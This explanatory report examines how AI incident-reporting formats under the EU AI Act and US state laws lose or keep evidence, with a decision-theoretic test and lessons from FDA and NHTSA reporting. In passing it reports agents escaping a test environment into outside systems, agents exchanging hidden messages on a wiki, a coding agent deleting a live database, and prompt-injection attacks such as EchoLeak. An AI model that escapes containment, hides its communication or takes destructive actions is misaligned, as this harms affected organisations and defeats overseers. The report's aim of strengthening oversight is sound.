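# How AI reporting formats lose or keep the evidence regulators need

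## Which AI reports the law requires and what regulators use them for

In AI reporting, companies that build AI systems tell public authorities, and sometimes the public, what those systems can do, how the companies tested them and what has gone wrong with them. Laws requiring this are recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and in August 2026 the EU gained the power to fine developers of these models.

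Every reporting duty comes with a format: the template, fields, level of detail and file type the company must use. The company writes the report from an underlying record of logs, test outputs and internal documents. The report must leave out most of that record, because nobody at an agency could read all of it. A format is lossy when it produces the same report for events or results that call for different responses.

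### Incidents, model documents and test results

An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused harm. Some regimes also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and ties it to harm that has occurred. The three American state laws use "critical safety incident", and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that they define it identically. A good incident report draws on an activity log, a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and actions.

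Documents about a model describe it before anything has gone wrong. The most common is the model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits; longer ones are called system cards. California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, but lets them include it in a model card. The law also requires the largest developers to send the state regular, confidential summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

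Test results are a third kind of report, though they rarely appear on their own. A developer runs the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and usually publishes an aggregate score, a single number (most often an average) for the whole set. Item-level data would show the input, output and grade for each question. SB 53 requires large developers to include a summary of their risk assessments' results in the transparency report, but it doesn't mention aggregate scores or item-level data.

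### Who reports what, to whom and by when

The AI Act requires the "provider", in practice the developer, to report incidents under two separate articles. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It requires reports only "without undue delay", but a Code of Practice signed by OpenAI and others sets specific time limits, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains.

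The state laws apply to frontier developers, which SB 53 defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority; for some systems the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (postponed) |
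| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; in the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to any suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
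| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Transparency report on a new model | The public | At or before release | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
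| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 in urgent cases | 1 January 2027 |

In December 2026, the duties in force are those of Article 55 and SB 53, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 55. California already runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents in confidence, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

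New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An Illinois incident report goes to two offices at once (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Both laws also require documents about models. New York requires transparency reports from all frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and Illinois requires summaries of risk assessments and a yearly audit by an independent third party (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

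The EU postponed Article 73 indirectly. Its Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since July 2026, left the article's start date at 2 August 2026 but delayed the rules that make a system high-risk, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 73 covers no systems until those rules apply. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, therefore dates the reporting duty from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as toys and lifts.

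The gap will last beyond those dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system on the market before December 2027 stays outside the rules until someone substantially modifies it. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also changed where some future reports will go. Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it, its reports will mostly go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority.

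The rules for filling in an Article 73 report are unfinished. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, with comments open until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Both are still drafts, according to a Latvijas Banka page that takes account of the Omnibus, so anyone who wants to change the high-risk template has about a year before the first company must use it. The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models in November 2025.

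### What regulators do with the reports

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists four purposes for incident reports: early warning, accountability, timely corrective measures and public trust. SB 53's opening findings refer to letting government "monitor, assess, and respond". These purposes are too broad to be much help in choosing the fields for a form, so it is easier to start from the decisions a regulator uses reports to make. There are roughly six: how to respond to an emergency, what caused an event, whether several firms have the same problem, whether a company's claim is true, whether to enforce the law, and whether to revise it. Information that settles one of these decisions often doesn't help with another.

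In July 2026, agents (AI models that use software to carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the first hours of such an emergency, an official needs to know whether the intrusion is still going on, which systems it has reached and whom to call. The AI Act accepts an incomplete first report because the explanation can wait, and SB 53 lets a developer amend a report.

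Finding the cause of the same breach requires different evidence. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's public account, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and how far their safeguards differed from those on public models. An investigator would look for the answers in activity logs and configuration files. The AI Act forbids providers of high-risk systems to make changes that could affect a later inquiry into causes before they inform the authorities, and the draft guidance lists changes to log files as something to look for.

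AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same month that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests. Regulators could more easily tell whether this was the same problem as OpenAI's if both companies filled in a few fields in the same way than if each wrote a long narrative. Those fields would record whether the company had meant to isolate the test, what route the model took out, and how many hours passed before anybody noticed.

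To check a company's claim, a regulator needs evidence that the company did not pick. If a system card reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, only item-level data would show whether the other 2% were trivial or the worst in the set. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify what they say. The European Commission has started by sending questionnaires to dozens of AI companies, mostly about safety and copyright (AFP, September 2026).

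Enforcement often depends on dates. TNW reported that OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a disused German wiki for two months, and that outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, whose spokesman would not say when the company had sent it. TNW observed that timing is the whole question under a standard of "without undue delay". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine for late reporting, an official has to show when the company learned of the event and when it reported it, but those dates don't explain why the agents exchanged the messages.

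Regulators need incident counts to revise a rule, especially counts of incidents the rule doesn't cover. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. To judge the 10^26-operation threshold, it would want to know about incidents with models below it, which SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report. The Legislature and the governor will receive anonymised, aggregated figures on critical safety incidents each year. This is a simple case of tiered access, in which the public, researchers and regulators get different levels of detail from the same record.

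Regulators can also ask for more information after they receive a report, but their powers to do so vary by jurisdiction. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand any further information it needs to assess whether a provider of a general-purpose AI model complies, and Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The section of California's SB 53 on incident reports requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives but gives it no such power. A format that captures little detail is therefore probably a bigger problem in California than in the EU, though EU regulators still need to know what to ask for, and the company must have kept the logs.

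### Why a regulator may not know

Sometimes the event was not reportable. Arnold and Llerena say the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside the three states' shared definition. In Europe, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described a debate over whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers a model that escapes its test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be.

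Sometimes the company conceals what happened. Lawmakers have other tools for that. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the AI Act backs the Commission's information requests with fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A better template will do little against a company that is willing to lie on it. (Nor will it help where the company itself has no idea, as seems to have been the case for a while with the wiki.)

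A company can answer every question truthfully and on time and still leave out evidence the regulator needs, because the format has no place for it. SB 53 requires little more than a date and "a short and plain statement" of the incident, and the New York wording reproduced by IRMI, an insurance publisher, is the same. For example, one breach might happen through a network connection that an engineer left open by mistake, and another through a previously unknown software flaw. Both could be truthfully described as "a model under test gained access to an outside system", even though the first calls for a better checklist at one company and the second may call for a warning to everyone who runs the software.

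A regulator may be unable to tell these gaps apart. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their July incidents before the news became public, according to an official quoted by Euronext. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking the two companies how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. Without access to the briefings and filings, an outsider cannot tell whether those details were missing because of a definition, a company or a form.

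The remedies are quite different, however. If a format has no room for the evidence, whoever writes the template can fix it. From here on, this report covers that problem, and discusses definitions only where they act as a filter. The Commission's draft guidance refers to a "filtering function" and justifies it on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action from them. That is a fair reason to have a filter, but an event that is filtered out produces no report, however good the form is.

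## How to test whether a format keeps the evidence

A designer can look for this kind of gap before any company has to use the form. The test requires a copy of the form and a real or made-up incident with more than one possible cause.

1. Name the decision that the regulator will make with the report.
2. List the rival explanations of the incident that would change that decision.
3. Fill in the form once for each explanation, truthfully but with no more detail than the rules require.
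4. Compare the completed forms. If they are the same, the format is lossy for that decision.

### The test on an invented incident

Suppose an insurer's AI agent emails a confidential customer file to an outsider. The agent may have read a web page where an attacker had planted instructions to send the file, an attack known as prompt injection. Or an administrator may have set a permission incorrectly, so the agent could open a folder it shouldn't have had access to, and it attached the file during ordinary work. The regulator has to decide whether to warn other companies. It should warn them if the web page was the cause, because their agents may read the same page, but if the cause was the permission setting, only the insurer has something to fix.

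The decision has to come first because a form can keep enough evidence for one decision but not for another. The customer needs to hear about the leak whatever caused it, so a form that doesn't ask about causes loses no evidence needed for notifying the customer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists the purpose of incident reports among the field's unsolved questions. For log analysis, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes establishing the purpose the first step.

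Listing the explanations is harder, since the test only covers causes that somebody has thought of, and published research covers those causes unevenly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public reports of incidents with AI agents. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that did harm in ordinary use. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes were an action on the wrong target (such as a live database instead of a test copy) and an agent with the authority to do something drastic without confirmation. A designer who had read only about the demonstrations would probably fill the form with questions about attackers. The list should also include the possibility that the AI did nothing. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted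 the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

In the third step the designer should write the shortest answers the rules allow, because some companies will. Free-text boxes need this test too, since Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports. A form that companies complete in stages needs a separate test for each stage, because a company may not know the cause when it first reports. Sidhu and colleagues' template has tick-boxes for suspected contributing factors, including "external factors", "deployment context" and "unknown". Once the insurer had traced the leak, it would presumably tick "external factors" for a planted web page and "deployment context" for a wrong setting, and the regulator could tell them apart. On the first day it would tick "unknown" in both cases.

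### How far a report moves the odds

Identical forms are easy to spot, but when the forms differ slightly, it helps to quantify the difference. Suppose the official starts at even odds between the two causes of the leak. We can then compare one sentence from a form with one feature of the activity log.

| Evidence | How often it appears if the cause was planted instructions | How often it appears if the cause was a faulty permission | Odds afterwards |
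|---|---|---|---|
| Form: "the agent emailed a confidential file to an outside address" | 100% | 100% | 50:50 |
| Log: shortly before the email, the agent read text telling it to send the file | 90% | 10% | 90:10 |
| Log: no such text | 10% | 90% | 10:90 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the frequency of the evidence under one cause divided by its frequency under the other. The sentence on the form is true under both causes, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of any answer that is equally likely under both, such as the size of the file. The log feature has a ratio of 9. Neither of its frequencies is 100% or 0%, because the attacker's text might be in an image that the log did not keep, and an agent might read such text, ignore it and leak the file by mistake. Over a hundred leaks like this one, an official with only the form would make the wrong choice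 about fifty times, and an official with the log feature about ten times.

Starting from even odds only keeps the arithmetic easy. Among incidents in ordinary use, Wang and colleagues count 2 prompt injections and 21 cases of unchecked authority, the closest match to a faulty permission. Those counts give planted instructions starting odds of 2:21, or a chance of about 9%, which the log feature would raise to about 46%. The official would still be unsure, but the feature would again have multiplied the odds by nine. Because this multiplier does not depend on how common each cause is, a designer can test a form without incident statistics.

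Completed forms can also differ in ways that don't affect the official's decision. Suppose a needless warning does little harm, so the official would send one whenever the chance of planted instructions is above 20%. If the odds start even, an answer that appears in 60% of leaks of one kind and 40% of the other moves them to 60:40 or 40:60. The chance of planted instructions is above 20% in both cases, so the official sends the warning whatever that field contains.

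A real product has had a flaw similar to the invented leak. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The hidden instructions were publicly known, but the reason Copilot followed them was not. Copilot may have failed to distinguish them from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories didn't include the evidence needed to tell which. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text, and the change logs for Copilot's defences before and after the patch. Without these, an outsider can't judge whether the patch fixed the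 cause.

### Why later analysis cannot restore what a report dropped

A format is in effect a rule for turning records into reports. Because reports are shorter than records, many different records must produce the same report, and a reader who has only the report cannot tell which record it came from. More staff, better statistics or an AI model that reads every filing won't help with this, because they would all work from the same reports.

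A reporting format is a many-to-one function f from records to reports. It is lossy for a decision if two records, r₁ and r₂, produce the same report (f(r₁) = f(r₂)) but have different best responses.

Real evidence is rarely so clean, so the precise version uses probabilities. Let S be the cause, X the record and Y the report. The company writes Y from X alone, so S can affect Y only through X. The data-processing inequality then gives I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X), where I is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two causes are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The log feature in the table removes about 0.53 bits of it, and the sentence on the form removes none. By the same inequality, further processing of the report cannot increase the information it contains about the cause.

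The two sides are equal when the report is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything in the record that bears on S. If the planted text is the only thing in the insurer's log that bears on the cause, even a yes/no box for it is as informative about the cause as the whole log. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, credits a 1947 paper by Blackwell with showing that it is rational to summarise data in this way. But a summary is sufficient only for a particular question. An official who wants to get the malicious page taken down needs its address, which the yes/no box doesn't record.

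Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, also calls one experiment more informative than another if, for every possible decision, a decision-maker can use the first to reach any level of risk they could reach with the second. He showed that this holds whenever someone could produce the second experiment's results from the first's by dropping detail or adding noise, which is called garbling. For two hypotheses, he also proved the converse, that the less informative experiment is always a garbling of the more informative one. Other mathematicians extended the converse to more hypotheses when the number of outcomes is finite, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the limit on outcomes.

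The insurer's form is a garbling of its log, because anyone with the log can produce the form by writing the same sentence whatever the log contains. Nobody can recover the log from the form, because they would have to turn the same sentence into one answer when the cause was a web page and another when it was a setting. That is impossible without already knowing the cause. According to the 1953 paper, a comparison with two hypotheses depends on two kinds of error, in this case missing an attack and warning about one that never happened. An official who uses the log feature makes each error 10% of the time. With only the form, the two error rates always add up to 100%, whether the official warns every time, never warns or tosses a coin.

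Often, neither of two forms ranks above the other. One might record exact times but nothing about the cause, and the other the reverse. The first is better for fining a late report and the second for preventing a repeat, and neither is a garbling of the other. Counting the bits in each form doesn't produce a ranking either. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* points out that one experiment can have higher mutual information than another without being better in Blackwell's sense. The experiment with lower mutual information will then be the better choice for some decision. A single "information score" for reporting formats would therefore mislead, and formats have to be tested against a specific decision.

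Noise also counts as garbling, and it gets into a form when two honest people answer the same question differently. Wang and colleagues had two AI models label each of their 253 incidents on six dimensions, such as the root cause and the type of harm, and a third model settled disagreements on 134 incidents. To test a form for noise, two people can complete it separately for each explanation. If their answers to a field differ as much within one explanation as between explanations, that field doesn't help tell the explanations apart.

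### Six kinds of loss

Forms can come out the same for at least six reasons, the simplest being a missing field. If the insurer's form has no question about what the agent read before it sent the email, the regulator won't learn about the web page from the form unless the insurer volunteers it.

Coarse categories are harder to notice because the form does have a field for the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same self-driving vehicle had two accidents, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A taxonomy without enough context could code both as a collision with physical injury and the same technical cause. A form that borrowed only the top level of Ezell and colleagues' own framework would have the same problem, because that level sorts causes into just system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Planted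 instructions and excessive access to tools are both contextual factors, so the two versions of the insurer's leak would fall into the same category. Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a technology-based scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

An average can hide the one case that matters. If a company reports that it took three days on average to notice ten leaks, it may have taken three days each time, or it may have noticed nine at once and missed the tenth for a month. (Averages of test scores have the same weakness.)

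Officials need identifiers to link related reports. If two insurers' AI agents leak files in the same week, the agents might share a faulty model version, or the timing might be a coincidence. Officials need the exact version on each form to tell the difference. To link reports on a single incident, Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority assign an ID at the first report and that the company quote it in its follow-ups. Without that ID, an official may count one leak three times or never match the explanation to the leak.

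Forced certainty occurs when a form demands an exact answer from someone who has only a guess. A company that knows the first email went out on 3 March and a company that thinks it was around then will both enter 3 March. To address this, the template from Sidhu and colleagues has reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Early details tend to be unreliable. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 incident records against better sources, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong.

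The last problem is late capture, where the form includes the right question but the answer is gone by the time anybody reads it. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. If the insurer discovers the leak in week six, "logs no longer available" is a truthful answer whichever explanation is correct.

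### Which losses a regulator can reverse

A loss is recoverable if the underlying record survives and the regulator can ask for it, and permanent if the company never made the record or has since deleted it. By the data-processing inequality, no analysis of the report alone can restore information the report has lost, but the regulator can still get that information by requesting the original record. Losses from late capture are permanent almost by definition, while other kinds are usually recoverable for a while.

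Ezell and colleagues build their recommendations on this distinction. They propose that the report include the exact model version, basic facts about the agent's tools, and redacted or non-sensitive parts of the activity log. The developer would keep the complete logs and the history of changes to the system, and hand them over on request. This would keep most private data out of routine filings. Because some evidence would stay with the developer, a designer should run the fourth step twice, first on the completed forms and then on the records the developer would still have when a request arrived. When the forms match, a request can recover the lost evidence only if the records differ.

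Even if the missing evidence can be recovered, someone has to look for it, and an official with two identical reports has no particular reason to query one of them. The short report therefore has to contain at least a clue. A yes/no box showing whether outside text contained instructions would be enough to prompt an official to ask for the insurer's log.

Some design choices can prevent regulators from recovering evidence that a report leaves out. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, anonymous reporting makes follow-up difficult or impossible, and firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear that it will come out in a lawsuit. Requiring more detail in reports could therefore, in principle, lead firms to keep less of it.

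When the record is gone, an investigator can sometimes run a new experiment instead. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and public accounts blamed the agent's use of the same database for development work and the live site. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline, along with a control version in which the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. The researchers attempted 108 such replications and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the new runs provide new evidence about how models behave and don't recover any lost evidence about the original event. They also depend on the report, because someone must already have named a cause to test. Of the replications that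 failed at first, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out, and 8 of those worked once the researchers added it. For the insurer's leak, a rebuilt web page and a rebuilt permission fault might both make an agent send the file. The experiment would then show that either could have caused the leak, but not which one did.

### The case for summaries

So far the argument favours long reports, largely because Blackwell's theory assumes that reading takes no time or effort. Under that assumption, more information is never worse. QuantEcon works through a model in which a buyer pays for information. The buyer does best to stop when the next piece costs as much as it is worth, which happens before they have bought everything available.

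The most obvious burden is on officials' time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns against setting thresholds so low that reports of doubtful use flood the system. Some industries filter reports in tiers, so that national and international bodies receive only those that are useful beyond one site. The burden of filing also discourages people from reporting at all, and an unreported incident is a bigger loss than any missing field. Companies may also have to report one event to several agencies. For cybersecurity alone, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

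Raw data can also make the answer hard to find. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), an analyst who has both the agent's logs and the application's source code tries to find where untrusted content got in. An automated analysis of the code finds 1,895 function calls that could have let it in. The logs narrow these to 1,518, and the analyst must trace each one through several parts of the code just to see whether it is relevant. This is difficult because the logs record what the agent did, while the flaw is in the underlying code. A regulator with the same files would have the same difficulty and probably less time.

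The test shows when a summary is too short for a named decision. It also identifies fields to cut, since a question with the same answer under every explanation provides no evidence. Weak questions provide little. In QuantEcon's figures, a signal that is right 80% of the time removes almost ten times as much uncertainty as one that is right 60% of the time, so it would take ten or more independent weak questions to match one strong one. A short form with a few strong questions can therefore give regulators more evidence than a longer form made up of weak ones.

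The test cannot show how many pages an official can read in a day, or how many companies will not report an incident because the form takes a week to complete. To estimate these numbers, a designer needs evidence from reporting systems that people have used. The test also doesn't help a designer choose which question to add when the form has room for only one more and the enforcement team and the engineers want different ones.

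## What four earlier reporting rules lost in practice

Four older reporting rules provide some of that evidence. They cover medical devices, automated cars, hiring software and social media moderation, and people have worked with all four long enough to find out what the formats leave out.

### The FDA's spreadsheets of device failures

Makers of medical devices in the US must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their products to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Normally they fill in a form for each event, with codes, tick-boxes and room for a written account. The FDA puts most of this in MAUDE, a public database that doctors and hospital engineers search for known problems. In 1997 the agency introduced alternative summary reporting. A maker could ask for an exemption for events that were already "well-known and well-characterized" and, if the FDA agreed, send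 a spreadsheet every few months instead of individual forms. There were 108 exemptions, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. Makers still had to use the ordinary form for almost all deaths.

FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists the spreadsheets' columns. Each row gave the maker, the brand and model, the date the maker learned of the event, whether it was a malfunction or a serious injury, and a code for what had gone wrong with the device. The date of the event itself was required only for some breast implants, and no column had room for a written account. The FDA published none of these rows until 2019 because, it says, their format didn't work with MAUDE.

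The argument for the spreadsheets was the volume of reports. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, recalls that thousands of reports arrived each month for about 15 reviewers. Many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". Spreadsheets let the reviewers quickly look for new problems or sudden rises in old ones.

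Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, noticed the gap after a surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up during an appendix operation and he found no similar cases in MAUDE. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. He published an article on the problem in 2013, but the explanation came only in March 2019, after reporters had questioned the FDA for months. In 2016, makers had filed 84 stapler reports publicly and nearly 10,000 by spreadsheet. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

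The FDA then prepared a fuller count for its advisers. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* repeats that count of 109,997 reports on staplers and staples received from 2011 through 2018, including 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions. More than 56,000 of the reports had never been public, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

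The public share was under 1% in one comparison and nearly half in the other, partly because the larger count includes reports on "staples" as well as "staplers". Experts told the reporters that the two names referred to the same problem. A surgeon who searched MAUDE under one name would have missed whatever the makers had filed under the other. The numbers also changed with the filing rules. Medtronic, a leading stapler maker, publicly reported 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it had lost its exemption. To anyone who saw only MAUDE, this would have looked like an elevenfold increase in problems with the staples.

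The public lost much more than the FDA, which had the rows all along, but the FDA lost something too. ECRI, a non-profit that investigates device accidents, found that in most of its stapler cases the device had worked as intended, and the harm came from misuse, such as clamping it on tissue that was too thick or on another instrument. A code for an opened staple line could describe either a faulty stapler, which a recall would help with, or a misused one, which calls for better training. A sentence or two from the surgeon would often show which it was. Reviewers who look for sudden rises may also overlook a failure rate that has been too high from the start. That might be why the FDA left staplers in its lowest risk class, alongside tongue depressors, for so long, though nothing in the record proves it.

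Some of the FDA's other exemptions were worse, because they let manufacturers report many events as one. Makers of pelvic mesh could file a single public "injury" report and send the details to the agency separately. One such report covered 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Heart-valve makers could do the same with deaths they learned of through patient registries, up to 347 in a single filing. In 2017 the FDA tried to make the main programme more visible by requiring a public "companion report" that gave the number of events in each quarterly spreadsheet. But anyone who counted reports would still get the wrong total, and anyone who later added the companion reports to the spreadsheets would count some events twice.

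The FDA ended the programme in June 2019, when 13 makers still had exemptions, and released the old spreadsheets, which contain more than six million records. ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* says that more than 350,000 apparent injuries from breast implants had gone into summary reports. The agency had already stopped summary reporting for those implants, as Abernethy and Shuren announced. Until February 2022, when the FDA added codes for patients' injuries, the released data showed what had happened to each device but not to the patient.

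In October 2021, the FDA moved surgical staplers for internal use to a higher risk class and required review before sale, warnings on the label and tests of how people use the staplers. According to the order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), the evidence the FDA relies on to reclassify a device must be publicly available. An agency bound by such a rule may be unable to use evidence it receives in confidence, even if that evidence is excellent.

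The FDA still accepts summaries. A successor programme lets makers of more than 5,600 types of device report malfunctions in quarterly batches, but these go into MAUDE, and the programme excludes deaths and serious injuries. MAUDE's field list now includes a marker for summary reports and the number of events each one covers. The FDA can also demand individual reports again if a problem needs a closer look. This seems a better answer to the volume problem, because the batches contain only the less serious events and everybody can see them. It still depends on the maker to recognise that an event was only a malfunction. ECRI points out that an injury may appear days later, and somebody then has to correct the report.

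### Crash reports on automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its Standing General Order covers two kinds of technology. "Level 2" driver assistance can steer and brake, but a human must keep watching the road. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

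Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. Makers and operators of automated driving systems must also report within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. They report crashes below that sum only in certain circumstances, for example if no other vehicle was involved.

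Under the order, a system counts as "engaged" if it was on, or if somebody tried to turn it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. If the form recorded only whether the system was on at the moment of impact, a car that handed control back to a surprised driver one second earlier would look the same in the data as a car that a human had driven all day.

The order does less to preserve the information available to the public. Companies may claim that three items are confidential business information: the automation system's version name, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA still receives all three, but without them the public records of two quite different crashes can be identical. In one, the system failed on a road it was built to handle, which suggests a defect. In the other, the driver turned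 it on somewhere it was never meant to work, and the remedy may be to prevent the system from being turned on there.

Tesla sells driver assistance under two names, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which have different abilities. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, covered three fatal crashes from the federal filings. The "or" in their headline reflects a record that omits the version, so drivers can't tell from it which product to be careful with.

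Companies usually defend such redactions as protecting trade secrets, and the argument has some merit, since a detailed narrative could reveal how a prototype behaves. NHTSA accepts it only for those three items. For the rest of the form, the agency says that similar crash information is already widely available from the police and from its own databases. It also tells companies to keep their claims narrow and warns that it may reject them.

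Having the narrative did not always help NHTSA either. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's first reports described the collision but left out that its car had then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Video from the car showed the dragging. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in 2024, and Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The omission was mostly a failure of candour, but a free-text box also makes it fairly easy to end the account early. A question such as "did the vehicle move after the first impact?" would have forced Cruise to either disclose the dragging or give a plainly false answer.

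The other large gap is exposure (how much the systems drove), because the order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million. The second company's crash rate is five times as high, but readers of the crash data would see only that it had fewer crashes. NHTSA acknowledges this limitation on its data page. Some companies publish mileage voluntarily, as Waymo does for its driverless cars, but they choose what to publish and when.

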